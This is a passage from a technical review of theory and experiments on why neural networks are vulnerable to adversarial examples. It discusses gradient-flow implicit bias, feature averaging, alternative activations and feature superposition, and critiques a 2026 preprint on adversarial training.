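Frei and colleagues studied two-layer networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They trained them with gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. According to an earlier result that they build on, once the loss is low enough for the network to label all $n$ training examples correctly, the direction of its weights converges to a stationary point of the problem

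$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i N_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

Here $N_\theta$ is the network's output and $\theta$ contains all its weights and biases. Gradient flow therefore favours networks that fit the data with small weights, although it may not find the smallest weights that do so.

Frei and colleagues proved that, with at least $k\ln^2 d$ training examples (about 8,500 in the example), every such stationary point labels almost all new inputs correctly. They also proved that a perturbation along $u$ with a length of order $\sqrt{d/(c^2k)}$ changes the answer on almost all of them, where $c$ is a lower bound on the share of clusters in each class. The theorem gives this length only up to a constant factor, so the figure of 10 is exact for the signed sum but only a rough guide for the trained network.

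Yet a robust network needs only $k$ neurons. In their construction, neuron $j$ has weights $4\mu_j/d$ and a bias of −2, and the output layer multiplies its value by $y_j$. The neuron outputs 2 at its own centre and 0 at all the others. They prove that this network withstands changes of length up to $\sqrt d/8$, or 12.5 in the example. Without noise, it takes a change of length 50 to bring the network's output to zero.

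The problem above shows why gradient flow does not lead to this network. Suppose we scale both kinds of network so that their output is ±1 at every centre, and balance the two layers to make the weights as small as possible. The robust network's squared weights and biases then add up to about 200, mostly because of the biases. For a network with one neuron for the sum of each class's centres, the total is only 0.28. In a linear classifier, smaller weights mean a larger distance from the boundary, but here the network with smaller weights has the smaller distance.

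The theorem holds for any network width and any starting weights, provided gradient flow reaches a low loss. The same perturbation works on every network that gradient flow might converge to, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) had already proved a similar result for attacks on nearly orthogonal training points. Frei and colleagues extended it to new inputs and to training sets with more examples than dimensions. They point out that when the noise is small, classifying each input by its nearest training example would be robust, so the training data contain enough information for a robust classifier.

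However, their condition on the clusters is strict. With 100 orthogonal clusters in 10,000 dimensions, it holds only if $\sigma$ is below about 0.0024. For $\sigma = 1$, it would require more than 8 billion dimensions. The condition also makes the data linearly separable, and Frei and colleagues only conjecture that their results hold for larger numbers of clusters that no linear classifier can separate.

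### Neurons that learn averages

Frei and colleagues' proof shows that the trained network is sensitive to all the clusters at once, but it doesn't determine the weights of individual neurons. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, did this by following gradient descent step by step. They used exactly orthogonal centres, noise with $\sigma=1$ and very small starting weights, and trained only the first layer. After enough steps, every neuron that votes for class $s$ has weights close to

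$$\lambda\sum_{j\,:\,y_j=s}\frac{\mu_j}{\|\mu_j\|_2^2},$$

where $\lambda$ is the same for all neurons. This is the average of the class's centres, up to a scaling factor. The network has almost perfect standard accuracy, but its robust accuracy is almost zero against changes of order $\sqrt{d/k}$.

The proof requires the dimension $d$ to be at least of order $k^{10}$, or about $10^{20}$ for $k = 100$ clusters. That is probably much more than necessary, because Li, Pan and colleagues saw the same averaging in an experiment with 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

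They also looked for feature averaging on CIFAR-10, merging the first five classes into one and the last five into another. They kept most of a pretrained ResNet-18 fixed, trained two new layers on its output, and treated the average output for each original class as a cluster centre. When they trained with the two merged labels, the weights for each merged class were about equally aligned with all five of its centres. When they trained with the original ten labels, each weight vector aligned mainly with one centre. This is weaker evidence than the synthetic experiment because the ResNet-18 was pretrained on CIFAR-10 and had probably already separated the ten classes into clusters.

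### Labels for individual clusters

Li, Pan and colleagues proved that more detailed labels help, as expected if averaging happens because two-class labels don't distinguish the clusters within a class. They trained a network to predict which of the $k$ clusters an input came from, then compared the total probability of the positive clusters with that of the negative ones. Each neuron converges to a single centre, and the resulting two-class classifier withstands changes of order $\sqrt d$, the best possible up to a constant factor.

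The detailed labels don't guarantee robustness by themselves. Suppose the neuron for each cluster uses the sum of all the centres in its class, with its own centre counted twice. At a centre, the correct neuron responds twice as strongly as the others in its class, and the neurons of the other class don't respond at all. The network therefore fits the cluster labels almost perfectly, but in the example a change of length 20 can make it choose the wrong class. So the robustness in the theorem also depends on gradient descent, which finds the network with separate centres instead of this one.

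Li, Pan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on either ten labels or two merged ones, and tested both on the two-class task. On MNIST (even against odd digits) and on CIFAR-10, the networks trained on ten labels were more robust to $\ell_2$ attacks. But ten labels are far from enough to make a network robust on CIFAR-10, since the standard network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on all ten classes had no robust accuracy against changes of size 0.5. Each class may contain further clusters that the network averages, or the remaining fragility may have a different cause.

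### Changing the activation

Min and Vidal kept the two labels and changed the neurons instead. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024), a neuron with weights $w$ responds with

$$\frac{\max(0,\,w^\top x)^p}{\|w\|_2^{\,p-1}}.$$

For $p=1$ this is an ordinary ReLU neuron. For larger $p$, the response falls more steeply as the angle between the weights and the input grows.

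This changes what a neuron learns early in training, when the weights are tiny and change mainly in direction. Each centre that activates the neuron and belongs to its class pulls the neuron's weights with strength proportional to $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between the centre and the weights. Suppose a neuron starts with a cosine of 0.6 to one centre and 0.3 to another. With $p=1$, the two pull equally hard, so the neuron moves towards their average. With $p=2$, the first pulls twice as hard, which only preserves the ratio between the two cosines. With $p=3$, it pulls four times as hard, and the neuron turns towards that centre alone.

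In the patch model, a cubic activation similarly amplified small advantages, but there the fragile pattern had the advantage. Here a neuron ends up near one of the centres in its class, all of which are equally strong.

Min and Vidal proved that a network with one such neuron per centre and $p\ge2$ withstands changes of up to nearly $\sqrt{d/2}$, while the network of averages fails just above $\sqrt{d/k}$. (Their centres have length 1, so their distances are multiplied by $\sqrt d$ here.) In 2024 they conjectured that training finds these networks. Li, Pan and colleagues proved the conjecture for ordinary ReLU neurons in a slightly different setting. Min and Vidal then proved it for $p>2$ in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025), assuming a squared-error loss, equal numbers of examples from each cluster, small starting weights and little noise.

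The later paper also proved that no classifier can withstand changes of length $\sqrt{d/2}$ on these data. With equal numbers of positive and negative clusters, changes of this length can fool any classifier on at least half of the inputs. The most accurate classifier possible is approximately the nearest-centre rule, whose robustness comes close to this limit, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict here as they do in the Tsipras model.

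Min and Vidal illustrated the result with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions. An ordinary two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer one, a tanh network and a linear classifier all failed to become robust, while the network with $p=3$ was nearly as robust as possible. The training algorithm can also matter. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) proved, for another arrangement of Gaussian clusters, that gradient descent makes a two-layer ReLU network learn a linear rule. Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight, learns a nonlinear rule closer to the most accurate one.

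The new activation may help on real data for a different reason than the one the theory gives. When Min and Vidal trained small networks to separate even from odd MNIST digits, robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks increased with $p$, and standard accuracy rose slightly. But the neurons did not learn individual digits, although the theory would suggest that they should. Robustness also improved when they trained networks to recognise all ten digits, a task without the hidden clusters that the theory assumes.

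### Is the fragility in the data or in the network?

These results suggest that each centre is a robust feature and that only the network's combination of them is fragile. Whether the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues agree depends on how the network reads a centre. We can score three features in the example without noise:

| Feature | Usefulness $\rho$ | $\gamma$ at $\varepsilon=5$ | $\gamma$ at $\varepsilon=12$ |
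|---|---|---|---|
| One centre, linear: $\mu_1^\top x$ | 0.10 | −0.40 | −1.11 |
| One centre, with a threshold (Frei and colleagues' neuron) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Signed sum of all centres: $u^\top x$ | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.20 |

As a linear feature, a single centre becomes non-robust at a budget of $\sqrt d/k = 1$, because it helps on 1% of inputs but an adversary can shift it on all of them. The signed sum remains robust up to a budget of 10, the highest critical budget of any linear feature on these data. The neuron's threshold makes the single centre robust, because a small change can't activate the neuron on inputs from other clusters. So the robust features in these data are nonlinear, and the network of averages does not learn them.

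The signed sum is also a function of the input that predicts the label, so at budgets above 10 it counts as a useful, non-robust feature of the data. Li, Pan and colleagues describe the averages as non-robust features. But the network is vulnerable because training selects this combination even though a robust alternative is available.

The relabelling experiment would not reveal that alternative. Suppose we attack the signed sum with changes of length 12 and give every input the opposite label. Each input's score moves by 12,000, from 10,000 on the side of its old label to 2,000 on the side of its new one. The maximum-margin linear classifier for the relabelled data is again the signed sum, which labels every ordinary input correctly. This is what Ilyas and colleagues would expect in World 2, where the adversary exploits real information about the class. But the nearest-centre rule is just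 as accurate and withstands changes almost six times as large.

Crawford and colleagues' measure compares separately trained networks. It would also attribute the fragility to a non-robust feature, because the perturbation along $u$ works on all of them. Transfer between networks can therefore come from a shared training bias, even when the data allows a robust solution.

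## Vulnerability from storing more features than dimensions

In Frei and colleagues' theorem, the network was large enough for a robust solution, but training did not find one. A layer can also be fragile because it has fewer dimensions than features to represent. The directions that represent the features must then overlap, so a change in one feature also shifts the network's estimates of others. This arrangement is called superposition, and the unwanted shift is called interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) suggested that superposition could help explain adversarial examples.

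### Packing features into a small layer

In their toy model, an input $x$ has $n$ coordinates, and each coordinate is a feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and is otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network compresses the input into $m$ numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $w_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the small layer. The loss is the squared difference between $\hat x$ and $x$, and there are no class labels. Elhage and colleagues tried several sizes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis, uses 100 features and 20 dimensions.

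The simplest case has two features in one dimension, with directions +1 and −1, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. If only $x_1$ is active, the first output is correct and the ReLU sets the second to zero. If both are active, they partly cancel and the reconstruction fails. The scheme therefore works well only for sparse features. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the scheme also needs the ReLU, because a linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained however sparse the features are. They count features as in superposition only if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each one.

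### How small pushes add up

Before the bias and the ReLU, the network's estimate of feature $i$ is

$$w_i^\top W x = \sum_j (w_i^\top w_j)\,x_j.$$

Without superposition, all the overlaps $w_i^\top w_j$ between different features are zero. But if 100 directions of length 1 share 20 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{80}{20\times 99}} = 0.20.$$

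Suppose one feature has the value 1 and all the others, including feature 2, are 0. Suppose also that feature 2's direction overlaps with every other feature's direction by 0.2 or −0.2. If its overlap with the active feature's direction is positive, the estimate of feature 2 is 0.2 instead of 0, and a bias of −0.2 corrects the error.

An adversary now changes each of the other 99 features by 0.01, upwards where the overlap is positive and downwards where it is negative. Together these changes have an $\ell_2$ size of 0.1, a tenth of the input's length. They raise the estimate of feature 2 by $99 \times 0.2 \times 0.01 \approx 0.2$, twenty times the change to any single feature, and the bias no longer cancels the total. The network therefore outputs 0.2 for feature 2, even though that feature is absent and the adversary did not change it.

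In general, an $\ell_2$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ can move the estimate by $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_j (w_i^\top w_j)^2}$. When the 100 directions are spread evenly, the sum equals the number of features per dimension, $n/m = 5$, so the attack can move the estimate by about $2.2\varepsilon$, compared with $\varepsilon$ without superposition.

The overlaps carry no information about feature 2, so this vulnerability belongs to World 1. But it may persist even with unlimited data. Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition may still be the best solution in that case, because it results from the layer's limited size.

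### Intervening on sparsity and on robustness

Elhage and colleagues attacked their models with input changes whose $\ell_2$ norm was at most 10% of the average input norm. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models in which the share of active features ranged from 100% to 10%, and attacked them with a single gradient step. Sparser features led to more superposition and more vulnerability, apart from an unexplained dip where features formed opposite pairs. Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, so the comparison varies more than superposition. They argue that this change in inputs should make the sparser models less vulnerable, contrary to their result, because fewer active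 outputs give an attack less to exploit.

They then trained models on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension, which they estimated from the sum of the squared weights. Their formula divides this sum by the number of features instead of dimensions, presumably by mistake, because the result could then hardly exceed 1. In the two models whose overlaps they plotted, the average interference was about twice as high in the non-robust model. Elhage and colleagues had also reduced superposition with adversarial training, but they needed attacks 80% as long as the input to eliminate it.

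The adversarially trained models were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

### Superposition in classifiers

These models reconstruct their input, whereas the adversarial examples discussed here fool classifiers. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built a toy classifier whose inputs contain evidence for $k$ classes, with the correct label being the class with the most evidence. The network has to pass this evidence through $m$ dimensions. An attack counted as successful only if the correct label, recomputed from the altered input, stayed the same. When $m = k$, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With $m$ fixed, robust accuracy fell as $k$ grew.

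They also computed the best perturbation from the overlaps and compared it with the one PGD found. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.92 to 0.97. This is weaker evidence than the test with $m = k$, because in a linear network their formula is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, which PGD would follow with or without superposition.

Attacks transferred between separately trained toy networks only when the networks had arranged their features similarly. The transfer rate was 5% when features were independent and 98% when correlations between features were strong enough to fix the arrangement. Attacks can therefore transfer because networks arrange features similarly, even if each feature would be robust in a larger layer.

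Stevinson and colleagues then put a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers, a type of image network. On CIFAR-10, overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the scores of the other classes. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional network had the stronger correlation but a standard accuracy of 58.7%, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, gave a correlation of 0.79 without a narrow layer. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

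Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition also explains the relabelling experiment, because adversarial perturbations contain combinations of useful features. This explanation fits random targets better than fixed ones. With fixed targets, strong class features would push accuracy below chance, but the observed accuracy was 43.7%.

### Measurements on ResNet-18

Nobody knows the true features of a trained image network, so the overlaps between them cannot be computed directly. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the layer activations of ResNet-18 networks, which had been trained on ImageNet against $\ell_2$ attacks of size 0, 1, 3 and 5. Autoencoders limited to 8, 16 or 32 active features reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, since an autoencoder should do worse when a layer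 holds more features with more overlap.

There is at least one other explanation, though they could think of none. A layer is also easier to reconstruct when its activity is concentrated in a few directions, whether or not its features overlap. Tsilivis and Kempe found this kind of concentration in the neural tangent kernel after adversarial training, but they did not measure layer activations.

Gorton and Lewis also found that PGD raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Interference would cause such an increase, but attacked images may also produce unusual activations that an autoencoder needs more features to describe. They acknowledge that their measures are indirect. They could not change superposition in the real network and measure the effect on robustness, so they could not estimate how much of the network's vulnerability superposition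 causes.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, got mixed results with a different measure. They computed each autoencoder feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation and defined the number of effective features as

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

Four features with equal shares give $F=4$, but if one has 97% and the others 1% each, $F$ is only 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition.

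Adversarial training raised $F$ in some networks and lowered it in others. On two-class versions of MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, $F$ as much as doubled. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, $F$ fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. Narrowing the network to a quarter of its width removed the rise.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks become robust by adding features if they have spare capacity and by losing features if they don't. This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet-18s classified ImageNet, a much harder task. However, $F$ measures how evenly a layer uses its autoencoder features, not how much the features' directions overlap. Bereska and colleagues recommend it only for comparing networks measured in the same way.

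### Seventy dropped features

Adam Elimadi's August 2026 preprint, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features. To test this, Elimadi used the model with 100 features and 20 dimensions. He multiplied 30 features by 6.0 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. He counted a feature as dropped if its direction $w_i$ was shorter than 0.01. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels he tested, from 0.78 to 0.90. The standard model dropped no features at the two highest levels.

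The match is exact, but the scaling nearly guarantees it. The attack size is limited to 10% of the average input length, or about 0.94 at a sparsity of 0.90, and almost all of the input length comes from the robust features. An active robust feature has a value between 5.4 and 6, while a non-robust one never exceeds 0.2. The adversary can therefore erase every active non-robust feature at once without reaching that limit. Dropping a non-robust feature also barely hurts the model, since replacing it with its average adds only about 0.003 to the mean squared error.

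The contrast with standard training is also less clear than it appears from the counts. The model returns a fraction $\|w_i\|^2$ of a feature's own value, so a feature whose direction has length 0.01 counts as kept even though the model returns only a ten-thousandth of its value. The standard model may have kept the 70 features in this sense without reconstructing them.

Elimadi also reports that dropped features had more harmful interference than kept ones. His formula computes interference from $WW^\top$, a 20 × 20 matrix whose rows correspond to hidden units, but overlaps between features are in $W^\top W$, which is 100 × 100. The formula as printed therefore cannot give a value for each feature, though this doesn't affect the count of dropped features.

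A larger problem is that the explanation does not cover the result it is meant to explain. In Gorton and Lewis's data, all 100 features have the same distribution, so none is less robust than another before training. Elimadi's first experiment also used identical features, and adversarial training still dropped more of them than standard training did. Something other than a fixed class of non-robust features must be responsible there. One possibility, close to Gorton and Lewis's intuition, is that standard training penalises average interference while adversarial training penalises the worst case, so each additional feature adds more to the loss.

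### Trimming or discarding

In Allen-Zhu and Li's purification theory, each neuron keeps its main direction and adversarial training trims only the dense mixture of small components along other directions, whereas Elimadi's model loses whole features.

Gorton and Lewis found that average interference halved, which fits both accounts. Halving every overlap would have this effect, but so would dropping 30 of 100 features, since only 49% of the pairs would remain. They also found that the arrangement of features looked strikingly similar in robust and non-robust models trained at the same sparsity. This fits discarding features a little better, but does not rule out small changes to the directions of those that remain.

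Trimming also has a limit in a small layer. In 20 dimensions, 100 directions of length 1 must have a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.2, so a model that has already spread them evenly can reduce the overlap only by shortening or dropping some. In purification, by contrast, the mixtures come from training and can be removed without losing the main directions. Both processes could therefore occur, with trimming in layers that have enough dimensions for their features and discarding in layers that don't.

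One could distinguish purification from discarding by starting adversarial training from a standard model and tracking the length and direction of each $w_i$. Under purification, nearly all the directions would keep their length and turn slightly, losing small components along many other features. Under discarding, some would shrink to zero while the rest stayed almost the same. For real networks, Bereska and colleagues propose training one autoencoder jointly on a standard and an adversarially trained network, to see whether robust training modifies features or replaces them. Measuring each feature's robust usefulness beforehand would show whether the features that disappear are the non-robust ones.

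### "Non-robust" without labels

The original definition of a non-robust feature requires a class label, which a reconstruction task does not have. One way to extend the definition is to replace the label with each feature's own unattacked value, scaled to mean zero and unit variance. Every feature then has a usefulness of 1. At a sparsity of 0.90, if the adversary uses its whole budget of 0.94 on one feature, robust usefulness is 0.67 for the features scaled by 6.0 and −8.9 for those scaled by 0.2. Elimadi's two groups therefore fit the extended definition.

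In the toy model, "non-robust" means only that a feature varies little compared with the size of the attack. The features are independent, so nothing can replace one that is dropped, and usefulness doesn't distinguish between them. In classification, other features predict the same label as a non-robust feature, so a network may be able to drop it without losing accuracy.

The same 70 features would count as robust against an attack smaller than about 1% of the average input length. Repeating the experiment with an attack that small would show whether adversarial training drops these features because the attack can reverse them or because they are small.
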